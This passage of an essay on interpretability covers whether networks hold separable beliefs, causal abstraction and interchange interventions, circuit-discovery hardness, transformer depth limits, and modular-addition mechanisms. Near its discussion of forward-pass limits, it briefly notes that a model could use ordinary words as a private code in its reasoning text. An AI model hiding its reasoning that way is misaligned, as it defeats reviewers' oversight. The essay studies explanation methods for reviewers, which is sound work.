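The code for eggs, 11001000, also switches on two input units that none of the first sixteen statements uses. Eight of Network B's weights lead out of those two units, and setting them to zero can't change any of the first sixteen answers. Doing so might not remove the answer about eggs either, and the separation depends on an accident of the coding, but the added statement did leave part of its trace in weights that don't affect the other answers.

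### Looking for beliefs elsewhere in the network

Ramsey and colleagues considered several suggestions about where individual beliefs might be found in the network. One was that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of hidden activations, (21, 75, 73, 12). They replied that beliefs last for years, whereas this pattern exists only while the network is processing that statement. Another suggestion was that the belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. This disposition does last, but the same weights underlie all such dispositions, so Ramsey and colleagues saw no way for one disposition to be active while another was idle.

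Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they could not rule out a third possibility, that the network stores propositions separately in some code that nobody has found yet. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the system can erase that sentence alone. They accepted that finding a similar code in a neural network would seriously undermine their argument, but thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely. That was a reasonable reply in 1990. Researchers can now look for such codes in trained networks, so the dispute is partly empirical.

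Andy Clark proposed a way to identify the active belief without finding a separate part for it. Stich illustrates the idea in *Do True Believers Exist?* with someone who sees a car crash and dials 999. They would not have called if they hadn't believed there had been a crash, but they would still have called if they hadn't believed that cats have fur. So the belief about the crash, rather than the one about cats, caused the call.

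Stich objects that Clark's test fails when a person has two sufficient grounds for a conclusion. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, and the test would then wrongly imply that the train belief played no part.

A more careful experiment can deal with this. Let *t* and *h* be 1 when the train and hotel beliefs are available. Let a backup unit *b* bring in the hotel only if the train is missing, and let *q* be the conclusion:

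$$b = \text{ReLU}(h - t), \qquad q = t + b$$

With both beliefs available, *b* is 0 and *q* is 1. Setting *t* to 0 raises *b* to 1, so *q* stays at 1 and the train belief seems not to matter. But if we hold *b* at 0, its value in the original run, and then set *t* to 0, *q* falls to 0, which shows that the train belief did cause the conclusion. This answers Stich's objection only for a network in which someone can change *t* and *b* separately, and Ramsey and colleagues deny that this is possible. Clark's proposal therefore can't replace the search for separate parts.

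Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, dispute an assumption behind that denial. By their account, Ramsey and colleagues assume that if the same units and connections encode several representations, using one means using them all. Forster and Saidel built a network as a counterexample. The two-fact matrix for Paris and Rome is another. All four of its weights help turn Paris into France, but the component that stores the fact about Rome adds (0, 0) to the result.

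The two patterns in this example are perpendicular, so a rotation would give each fact its own column, and a critic could fairly object that the facts are hardly distributed. But in a network that stores three facts by the same method, with cues of equal length 120 degrees apart, each cue produces its own output minus half of each of the other two, so all three facts contribute to every response.

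But separate causal roles can be a matter of degree. Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, argues that folk psychology isn't strictly modular either, because a belief explains an action only against a background of other beliefs, desires and skills. He suggests that representations in a network may be more or less operative in a given computation. Knowing how operative each one was would be enough for many reviews. If investigators learned that nine tenths of the support for a conclusion came from the belief about the train and one tenth from the belief about the hotel, they would know which to check first.

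### Whether folk psychology needs separate parts

In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) accepts that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity, but rejects the inference that a proposition plays no causal role if the network has no discrete part for it. A pattern spread across the whole network could still have effects. Ramsey and colleagues needed to show that distributed representations have no effects to rule this out, but they didn't try to.

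Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists can correctly say that the gene causes the disease even if the chemical structure that realises it has no special importance in biochemistry. The example fits poorly, because biochemists had traced the disease to a single changed amino acid in the 1950s, and knowing the exact change later allowed laboratories to test DNA for it. The general point still holds, since what scientists in one field treat as a single cause may be a complicated arrangement in another.

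On Egan's "minimalist" view, folk psychology includes the claim that beliefs are internal causes of behaviour, but no claim about how they are built. Children can competently attribute beliefs by the age of six or seven, and there is no evidence that they have any view about cognitive architecture. Some discoveries could still show that something lacked beliefs. Egan imagines finding that a robot behaves like a person because Martian scientists move its limbs and speech organs by remote control. But on this view, finding that a brain stores information in distributed weights would not show that it lacked beliefs.

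Egan is probably right that distributed storage wouldn't show that beliefs don't exist. Stich also later doubted the conclusion that there are no beliefs, since a theory can be badly wrong about things that do exist. He came to think that the claim may be neither true nor false. This doesn't help a reviewer much, because even if a model believes, in Egan's minimal sense, that a loan applicant has large debts, the reviewer still needs a way to find out whether that belief led to the refusal.

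### Thoughts with parts that recombine

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988) had a different objection to neural networks as models of the mind. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity and explained it by saying that both thoughts have the same parts in different positions, as the two sentences do. They argued that thoughts must have such parts and that a neural network's states don't. A network that simply switches on units labelled "John", "loves" and "Mary" is in the same state for both thoughts. The labels help people interpret the units but don't affect the network's processing. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network could at most be the hardware on which a system of symbols runs.

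Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that some networks could run a symbol system. Corbí replies that if a network can do this, then states with parts can arise from states without them, so thoughts might also arise from the network's states with no symbol system in between. Chalmers, in an early paper on the dispute, argues that the structure of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is also flawed because, as it stands, it would rule out every network, including those they accept could run a symbol system.

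Paul Smolensky gave a constructive answer, known as tensor product representation. It represents each thing (a "filler") and each position (a "role") as a list of numbers. To put a filler in a role, it multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and it then adds the results for all the roles. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the lover be (1, 1) and the loved one (1, −1). "John loves Mary" is then

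$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and "Mary loves John" is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The arithmetic is the same as for storing facts in a weight matrix, but these four numbers are activations. To find the lover in the first thought, we multiply each row by (1, 1) and add, which gives 4 − 2 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4, or John's pattern doubled. Multiplying by (1, −1) instead gives (6, 2), which is Mary's pattern doubled. We can therefore recover both patterns, although none of the four numbers represents John or Mary on its own.

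Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that a merely recoverable part isn't actually present, so it can't cause anything. But the two matrices differ only in the signs of the second column, so a network can swap the two roles by flipping those signs, without extracting the name in either role. The same operation would take a network from "John is taller than Mary" to "Mary is shorter than John", for any two people. In the same early paper, Chalmers reports experiments in which networks performed such structure-sensitive operations on distributed representations.

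Fodor and Pylyshyn still have a good point about explanation, because tensor products show that a network can be systematic but don't show that it must be. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a model that handles "John loves Mary" will also handle "Mary loves John".

### Knowing a rule that nobody wrote down

A network that flips the same two signs for every pair of people in a sense has the rule for swapping them, even though nobody wrote the rule into it. Philosophers of language had already tried to define this sense for human speakers, who follow grammatical rules they can't state. W. V. Quine pointed out that many sets of rules fit the same behaviour, which raises the question of what makes it true that a speaker follows one set and not another. According to Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, Gareth Evans answered that tacit knowledge consists of dispositions,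 and that a correct theory of it has to match their causal structure.

Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make a hundred sentences. One speaker has memorised the meaning of each sentence. Another has learned the twenty words and works out each sentence from its two parts. Both understand the same sentences, but an injury could reveal the difference. If the second speaker forgot one name, they would lose all ten sentences containing it, whereas the first speaker could lose any one sentence and keep the other ninety-nine.

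Martin Davies turned this into a general criterion, causal systematicity. When a system's judgements fit a rule, the system tacitly knows the rule only if a single mechanism produces all of those judgements. The mechanism must take the system from input to output as the rule describes, not just appear "somewhere along the way", as Egan quotes Davies. This condition excludes trivial common causes such as Network A's output unit, which doesn't count as knowledge just because every answer passes through it.

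In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) applies the criterion to a language model that answers "Paris" to several prompts about the Eiffel Tower and "Berlin" to several about the Brandenburg Gate. To find out whether the network uses one mechanism for all the Eiffel Tower prompts or has memorised each prompt separately, a researcher changes the suspected mechanism. The Eiffel Tower answers have a common cause if they all change together, but if only one changes, that answer was stored separately.

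Davies thought that distributed networks would fail his test. He also required inputs with the same meaning to share some physical property that sends them to the same mechanism, and in a distributed network they may not. Smolensky had pointed out that the pattern for coffee in a cup differs from the pattern for coffee in a jar, and the two have only a family resemblance. Budding replies that words with similar meanings lie close together in a language model's activation space, and that this closeness can serve as the shared property.

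Nearby points may often share a mechanism, but closeness doesn't guarantee it. A network can treat two nearby points quite differently if a threshold falls between them. Two different patterns can also share a mechanism, because one set of weights can respond to what they have in common. Evidence about whether a mechanism is shared has to come from changing the mechanism, as Budding also recognises, not from the layout of the space.

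A reviewer can use the criterion to look for separate steps in a network that has no written rules. Suppose a network refuses loans, and an auditor suspects that it follows the rule "refuse if monthly debts exceed half of monthly income". The auditor collects applications on both sides of the limit and looks for an internal state that is present only when debts exceed it. Removing that state should reverse the refusals that depended on the debts and leave other refusals unchanged. Adding it while the network processes an application with small debts should produce a refusal. If both predictions hold for applications the auditor hasn't used before, "the debts are too high" is probably a step in the network's computation. If each refusal needs a different change, it isn't. The modern, formal version of this idea is causal abstraction, which tests whether a network and a simpler algorithm still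 match when someone changes the corresponding parts of both.

The auditor's test can only confirm or reject a rule that somebody has thought of. A mechanism can also pass the test without being readable. Following Davies, Budding does not require the common cause to have a meaning that people can state. In the hand-built animal network, the first hidden unit is a single cause behind seven correct judgements, but it detects a number of active pairs.

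### Logging beliefs and goals

In 2025, Chalmers proposed a thought log that would give reviewers readable statements of an AI system's attitudes to propositions, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. The log is the long-term goal of what he calls propositional interpretability, which means explaining a system by these attitudes. In his example of a system playing chess, the log records the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log would be impossible, because anything that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so a practical log would record only active or important states.

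A list of active concepts leaves out how they fit together, as Chalmers's "kill humans" example showed. Tensor products can represent this structure, whereas adding the patterns for John and Mary gives (4, 3) whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. The log also has to record the attitude, such as whether something is a belief or a goal. A lender's model might represent that members of some group are often refused loans. This could be a true belief about past lending, or it could be a goal, in which case the model is discriminating.

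Chalmers draws on two ideas from the philosophy of mind to decide what an internal state represents. The first is information, or what the state normally correlates with, and the second is use, or how the state affects later processing and behaviour. A unit represents cats in the information sense if it becomes active when the input is a picture of a cat, and in the use sense if activating it makes the system talk about cats. Neither idea seems sufficient alone, because information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open.

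Chalmers also answers several objections to the project. Some people deny that AI systems have beliefs because they think these systems lack minds. He replies that a log can record "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has something like a representation that the room is at 60 degrees and a goal of 70. Others object that belief and desire are crude categories from folk psychology, and he is willing to refine or replace them. A third objection is that the algorithm already predicts everything the system does. He accepts that it may predict better, but argues that it doesn't explain why the system acted and can miss generalisations that an explanation in terms of goals and beliefs captures.

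A more technical difficulty is that what a state represents may depend on the system's surroundings. Many philosophers hold that a person's word "water" refers to H₂O because H₂O fills the lakes around them, and would refer to something else on a planet with a different but similar liquid. Chalmers suggests that the log could include facts about the environment, or use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". Another difficulty is that models often give wrong or changeable answers. He points out that a stable wrong answer suggests a false belief, and that an answer which varies with the wording suggests different judgements at different times, both of which also occur in people.

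Chalmers also says that a system can have propositional attitudes without an architecture built around them, which is close to Egan's view. That may be enough for a list of attitudes. But his ideal log also records the links between attitudes, which he calls "reason logging", and those links need the separate causal roles that Ramsey and colleagues said some networks lack. Suppose a log lists "the debts exceed half of income" and "the applicant lives in a poor district" just before a refusal. The reviewer has to ask which one the system relied on, just as one might ask whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the train or the one about the hotel. To find out, someone has to change one of the two states while holding the other fixed.

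## Formal results on when a network carries out a sequence of steps

Changing one internal state while holding another fixed can show what a single answer depended on. To conclude that a network carried out a particular sequence of steps, a researcher needs many such changes and an exact prediction for each. In causal abstraction, researchers derive these predictions from an algorithm that a person can read, then check whether the network's behavior matches them.

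In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues ask when such an algorithm faithfully summarizes the network's arithmetic. They note that researchers can set any activation to any exact value, which nobody can do with the weather or a brain.

### Testing for an intermediate sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, pair each variable in an algorithm with a part of the network and check that changing either member of a pair has the same effect on the output. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates this with the sum (a + b) + c. The algorithm adds *a* and *b* to get an intermediate sum *S*, then adds *c*. On the input (1, 3, 5), *S* is 4 and the total is 9. On (4, 5, 6), *S* is 9. If we run the algorithm on (1, 3, 5) but replace *S* with the 9 from the other run, the total becomes 9 + 5 = 14.

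Let *h* be the part of the network that supposedly plays the role of *S*. The network matches the algorithm if the same swap has the same result for every pair of inputs *x* and *x′*:

$$N\big(x;\; h \leftarrow h(x')\big) = A\big(x;\; S \leftarrow S(x')\big)$$

Here *N* is the network's output, *A* is the algorithm's output, and the arrow means "replaced by the value it takes on *x′*". Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

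Suppose a network has three hidden units that hold *a* + *b*, *c* and *a*, and its output is the sum of the first two. Swapping the first unit's value gives 14, as the algorithm predicts. Swapping the third unit's value never changes the output, so the test correctly shows that the network doesn't use that unit, even though anyone could read *a* from it.

Suppose another network has two hidden units, a + c and b, and adds them. It gives the right total for every input, but the match fails. Swapping the first unit gives 10 + 3 = 13, and swapping the second gives 6 + 5 = 11. No other way of reading the two units would recover a + b, because the inputs (1, 3, 5) and (2, 3, 4) both produce the hidden values 6 and 3, while a + b is 4 for the first input and 5 for the second.

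Testing only the answers could never distinguish these two networks. Stanford AI Lab reports that, in practice, some models score perfectly on a task but not on interchange interventions. A developer can also train a network to have a certain structure by correcting it whenever a swap gives something other than 14.

### One network, two orders of addition

In a distributed network, *S* may not have a unit of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) address this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* by learning a rotation of the activations and making the swap in the rotated coordinates. The 45-degree rotation of the two-fact matrix, which gives Paris and Rome a unit each, is a small example.

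But a perfect score on this test doesn't guarantee that the network has separate steps. For example, a network could have three hidden units that just copy *a*, *b* and *c*, and an output that adds all three at once. We can describe the first two units by their sum and difference, which is a rotation apart from a change of scale. For the input (1, 3, 5), the sum is 4 and the difference is −2. Replacing the sum with 9 and keeping the difference changes the first two units to 3.5 and 5.5, so the output is 3.5 + 5.5 + 5 = 14. This works for every pair of inputs, so the network perfectly matches the algorithm that adds *a* and *b* first.

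It also perfectly matches the algorithm that adds *b* and *c* first. Their sum is 8 on (1, 3, 5) and 11 on (4, 5, 6), and swapping in the 11 gives 1 + 11 = 12, as that algorithm predicts. But the network adds neither pair first. So although the total depends on *a* and *b* only through their sum, it would be wrong to tell a reviewer that the network worked out that sum before adding *c*.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that in small trained networks, too, several algorithms can fit the same network equally well, and one algorithm's variables can match several different parts of it. We could accept this and require only that an explanation predict what the network will do, or allow people to control it. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to forecast failures, because two explanations that always give the same forecast are equally useful. It is less satisfactory for someone who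 wants to know why they were refused a loan, if one explanation cites their income and the other their district.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Rotations are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map between network and algorithm can be any reversible function of each layer's activations, then practically any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

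- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The second and third assumptions explain why the result holds. If every input produces a different pattern of activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the pattern and look up the value the algorithm would have computed. If some pattern leads to every output, the map can also respond to a swap by selecting a pattern that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to produce a different pattern for each input. The result doesn't apply to the network with hidden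 units a + c and b, because (1, 3, 5) and (2, 3, 4) produce the same activations. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models roughly satisfy both assumptions, although there are known exceptions.

They also trained such maps. In one task, the model had to name the recipient in a sentence where one person gives something to another. The algorithm's only intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. Of the Pythia language models they used, those with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, and those with 31 million and 70 million had not. Yet a non-linear map reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size they used, even though models with random weights couldn't have been carrying out the algorithm.

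One response is to allow only linear maps, on the grounds that they are too simple to do the computation themselves. The experiments offer some support: as the 410-million-parameter model trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with its performance on the task, while the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout. But there is good evidence that networks store some features non-linearly, and a linear search could miss them. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in this case but say they can't justify the intuition formally, and they recommend deciding case by case.

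The three-number network shows that linear maps don't guarantee a unique answer either. I put more weight on whether the map works on new material. Sutter and colleagues found that the map had low accuracy on sentences with names that weren't in its training data.

 

A reviewer assessing a claimed match should therefore ask what kind of map the researchers allowed, whether they chose that kind before they saw the results, and how well the resulting map worked on inputs unlike those used to find it.

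### The cost of finding the responsible neurons

Researchers can also start from the network rather than an algorithm and look for a circuit, a small set of neurons that produces the answer. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how much computation this search takes for MLPs.

One problem Adolfi and colleagues study is finding a set of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one input when every other neuron is off. Checking a proposed set takes a single run, but finding one may take far longer. A network with 300 neurons has about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ different sets of ten, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need 44 years to check them all. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for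 thousands of other problems for which researchers have found none in decades. Finding a set that works on every possible input is harder still, because even checking a proposed set may then take a very long search.

Finding the smallest circuit is still hard in shallow networks, and so is finding one that is only close to the smallest. But some weaker versions of the problem are easy. For example, we can turn off neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one. The neurons still on are enough to produce the original output, and turning off the restored neuron would change it. This takes at most one run per neuron. However, the set may include many neurons that contribute nothing, and removing neurons in a different order may give a different set.

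Adolfi and colleagues think that popular circuit-finding programs succeed at roughly this easier task. That would explain why the circuits they find often contain superfluous neurons or fail on inputs outside the test set. The easier task may be enough for a reviewer of one decision, because an explanation can be useful without being the shortest possible. The reviewer can also feasibly check whether removing any combination of neurons from a short list of suspects changes the answer, because ten neurons have only 1,024 combinations, however large the network is.

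These hardness results concern the worst case, which includes networks that nobody would train. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. In 2025, Adolfi and colleagues accepted this possibility but thought the experimental evidence was against it.

### Which of these results rest on conjectures

Neither the theorem about unrestricted maps nor Adolfi and colleagues' proofs that circuit problems are NP-hard depend on an unproved conjecture. But the conclusion that no fast method exists depends on P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are not easy to solve. A proof of P ≠ NP would make that conclusion unconditional. The conjecture was still open on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow advised readers in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) not to expect AI to settle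 it soon. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, disagrees and feels that a proof is not far off.

The claim that shallow networks don't help depends on a stronger conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. Roughly, this means that for some problems the growth in computing time can't be confined to one small quantity, such as the number of layers. One argument for the conjecture relied on the exponential time hypothesis, according to which 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with *n* true-or-false variables, takes time that grows exponentially with *n*. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, so the argument no longer supports the conjecture. But as Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the hypothesis being false doesn't make its consequences false.

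Could the new 3-SAT algorithm speed up the search for circuits? Adolfi and colleagues had suggested translating the one-input problems into logic puzzles of this kind. The new algorithm's running time is about 2 to the power of

$$O\!\left(n \cdot \frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)$$

The fraction shrinks very slowly. For a million variables, the fraction is still about 0.7 with natural logarithms, ignoring the constant hidden by the *O*. The translation may also need far more variables than the network has neurons. Fortnow notes that this is why the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem.

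### How many steps fit into one forward pass

Each transformer layer runs attention and then an MLP, so an 80-layer transformer has 160 sequential stages in a forward pass, however hard the question is. If it writes 1,000 tokens before answering, each pass can build on the previous one, and the longest possible chain grows to about 160,000 stages.

One example is tracking the order of five cups. The input is a list of instructions, each of which rearranges the cups, and the answer is their final order. A person would follow the instructions one by one, and a model can do the same in writing by noting the order after each instruction. Within a single pass, the model can use fewer steps by combining instructions in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. That reduces 64 instructions to one in six rounds, and a million in twenty. But longer lists still need more rounds, and the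 model has a fixed number of layers.

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that circuits in a class called TC⁰ can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. These circuits have a fixed depth and use gates that count their active inputs. The cup problem is among the hardest in another class, NC¹, whose circuits can get deeper as the input gets longer. If the two classes differ, no such transformer can solve the cup problem for lists of every length in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that transformers can overcome this limit by writing intermediate tokens.

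The conclusion about cups depends on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis doesn't settle. Anthropic's November 2026 proof of VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply, doesn't settle it either. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains that the result doesn't carry over to ordinary logic circuits and that its technique can't separate the traditional classes. However, some depth limits have been proved without assuming a conjecture. In 2024, Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved that for a language model with *L* layers to apply *L* functions in sequence, its width must grow as a power of the input length.

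All of these theorems are about inputs of unlimited length, so they don't establish how many cup instructions a particular model can handle in one pass. We can find that out only by running the model. The theorems also don't imply that the model's internal steps would be the ones a person expects. A model that combines instructions in pairs never computes the order of the cups after the third instruction, so a reviewer who looked for that order wouldn't find it, even if the model's answer was right.

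The limit is more helpful to a reviewer for longer calculations, because a chain of dependent steps that is too long for one pass has to go through the written tokens, so at least part of the text must have helped cause the answer. This doesn't apply to a design that feeds activations back into the network without turning them into tokens. Even where it does apply, reviewers may not be able to understand the text, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code.

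### Networks that encode a set of logical statements

Some researchers build logic into networks and need a way to tell whether they have succeeded. Odense and d'Avila Garcez give a general definition in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* (2022). They start with a knowledge base, which is a set of logical statements, and a rule for translating each state of the network into information about what is true. The network encodes the knowledge base if the states it settles into, taken together, give exactly the ways of assigning true and false that make all the statements true.

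Take a knowledge base with one statement, "if it rained, the streets are wet". Let *r* be 1 if it rained and *w* be 1 if the streets are wet. The statement rules out only (1, 0), rain with dry streets. A network can encode it by leaving *r* alone and repeatedly updating *w*:

$$w \leftarrow 1 \text{ if } r + w > 0.5, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The states (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) stay as they are, and (1, 0) changes to (1, 1). A different network leaves *w* alone and updates *r*:

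$$r \leftarrow 1 \text{ if } r + w > 1.5, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The second network settles in the same three states as the first, so it encodes the same statement. But from (1, 0), which represents rain and dry streets, the first network moves to (1, 1), adding the belief that the streets are wet, while the second moves to (0, 0), dropping the belief that it rained. This two-unit example illustrates Harman's distinction between logic and reasoning. The definition establishes which statement a network's settled states encode, so reviewers can use it to check that a builder has put in the right rules. To learn how the network reached a state, however, they have to watch the updates.

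The result also depends on the translation. If we exchange the meanings of the two units, the same networks encode "if the streets are wet, it rained", which is often false. The builder of a network designed to hold a knowledge base can supply the translation, but for an ordinary trained model, researchers have to find it and test it by experiment.

### Proofs that understanding makes shorter

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proposes grading an explanation of a network by trying to use it to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. If the explanation is good, the proof should be short and the guaranteed accuracy should be close to the real one.

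They studied small transformers with one attention layer and no MLP that had learned to pick the largest of several numbers. Running such a network on every input proves its accuracy, but with four numbers from 0 to 63 there are already 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. If a researcher discovers that the network attends most strongly to the largest number and copies it, it may be enough to check, for each pair of numbers, that the larger attracts sufficiently more attention than the smaller. There are only 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs.

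A proof that takes this shortcut must use the worst case for everything it doesn't calculate exactly. If the explanation leaves out something important, the guaranteed accuracy falls well below the real one. A vague or mistaken explanation of the network therefore can't produce a short proof with a strong guarantee, however plausible it sounds. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding led to shorter proofs, and that the strength of the guarantee could measure how faithful an explanation was.

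Small errors without any pattern were the main obstacle. If ten parts of a network each differ from the explanation by up to 0.1, a proof has to allow for a total error of 1. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the typical total is about 0.3. Large models have far more parts, so worst-case allowances could make the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing these allowances with estimates of the typical case, which would give up some of the proof's certainty. They also couldn't shorten one part of the proof by much, and the proofs didn't lead them to any new kind of insight into the network.

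A proof of this kind also needs an exact definition of a right answer, such as "the largest number in the list." Nobody has a comparable definition of a good diagnosis or a fair loan decision. A lender could still try to prove something narrower, such as that changing an applicant's district never changes the decision. That proof may be too long to carry out, depending on how simple the trained network's internal workings are, which researchers can only learn by examining them.

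## Experiments on small networks whose weights can be read completely

Networks trained to do modular addition are among the most closely studied neural networks. Addition modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this addition and worked out its method from its weights. Later studies of such networks build on their work.

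They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, which suggests that it had memorised the training pairs. It started to get nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs.

### Following 50 + 80 through the network

The network first turns each number into an angle, stored as a cosine and a sine. It does this at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, each number is 14/113 of a full turn further round the circle than the one before. The number 50 is therefore 700/113 of a turn from zero, which is six whole turns plus 70.1 degrees.

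| Number | Angle at frequency 14 | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.1° | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| 80 | 328.1° | 0.85 | −0.53 |

The attention part and the MLP then combine the two numbers according to the school formulas for adding angles:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

Here the cosine is 0.34 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.53 = 0.79, and the sine is 0.94 × 0.85 − 0.34 × 0.53 = 0.62. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees, the angle for 17. The network does not need to subtract 113, because 113 steps make exactly 14 full turns, so 130 and 17 have the same angle.

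Finally, the network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The score for 17 is 1, but 25 is only 3.2 degrees away at this frequency, so it scores 0.998. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) says the network uses several frequencies because, on a single circle, the right answer's neighbours score almost as well. At frequency 35, 25 is nearly opposite 17 and scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 totals 5, 25 totals 1.4, and no wrong answer totals more than 2.6.

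### How the ablations confirmed it

Nanda and colleagues found these waves throughout the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. The weights from the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies.

A regular pattern might still play no part in the answer, so they also changed the network and measured its loss, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Replacing the 433 neurons' outputs with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%. Keeping only the ten patterns in the neurons' output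 halved the loss, and removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, above the 4.73 for guessing at random among 113 numbers.

The same ablations showed how the network changed during training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it answered the training pairs correctly throughout, but removing the five frequencies did more and more damage. The network was shifting from memorising answers to computing them with trigonometry, and its accuracy did not show this on either the training pairs or the remaining pairs.

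This network does well on the four tests. Its steps are separate and concern the two numbers, and the ablations show that the steps caused the answer. Once researchers have translated the weights, someone who knows trigonometry can read the steps and check that 0.79 is the right cosine. But these aren't the steps of school arithmetic. A reviewer wouldn't find the intermediate total of 130, and the network does five similar calculations side by side instead of one chain of steps.

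The knowledge is also distributed. The network represents each number's cosines and sines as patterns over 128 activations, 44 neurons work mainly at frequency 14, and every sum uses the same weights. Like the hand-built animal network, it works in separate steps, but no part of it stores the sum 50 + 80 = 17.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock and argued that some networks use a different one. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at the same value for every position. The clock has to multiply one input by the other, and fixed attention can't do that. Zhong and colleagues concluded that networks with fixed attention average the two points instead. They called this method the pizza because the average lies inside the circle, where a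 pizza's toppings would be.

For 50 and 80 at frequency 14, the average is (0.59, 0.21), which is at an angle of 19.1 degrees. This is half of the 38.2 degrees for 17, so the rest of the network has to double the angle. The point is 0.63 from the centre, whereas the clock's result would be at a distance of 1. The method fails when the inputs are opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the average can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10.

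The two methods therefore predict different scores. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the angles of the two inputs and a possible answer, the scores are

$$\text{clock: } \cos(x+y-z) \qquad\qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{x-y}{2}\right|\cos(x+y-z)$$

Only the pizza method's scores depend on how far apart the inputs are. In a network with fixed attention, Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time and found that the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, while the clock formula explained 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, the right answer's score depended much less on the distance between the inputs. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks changed sharply from one method to the other.

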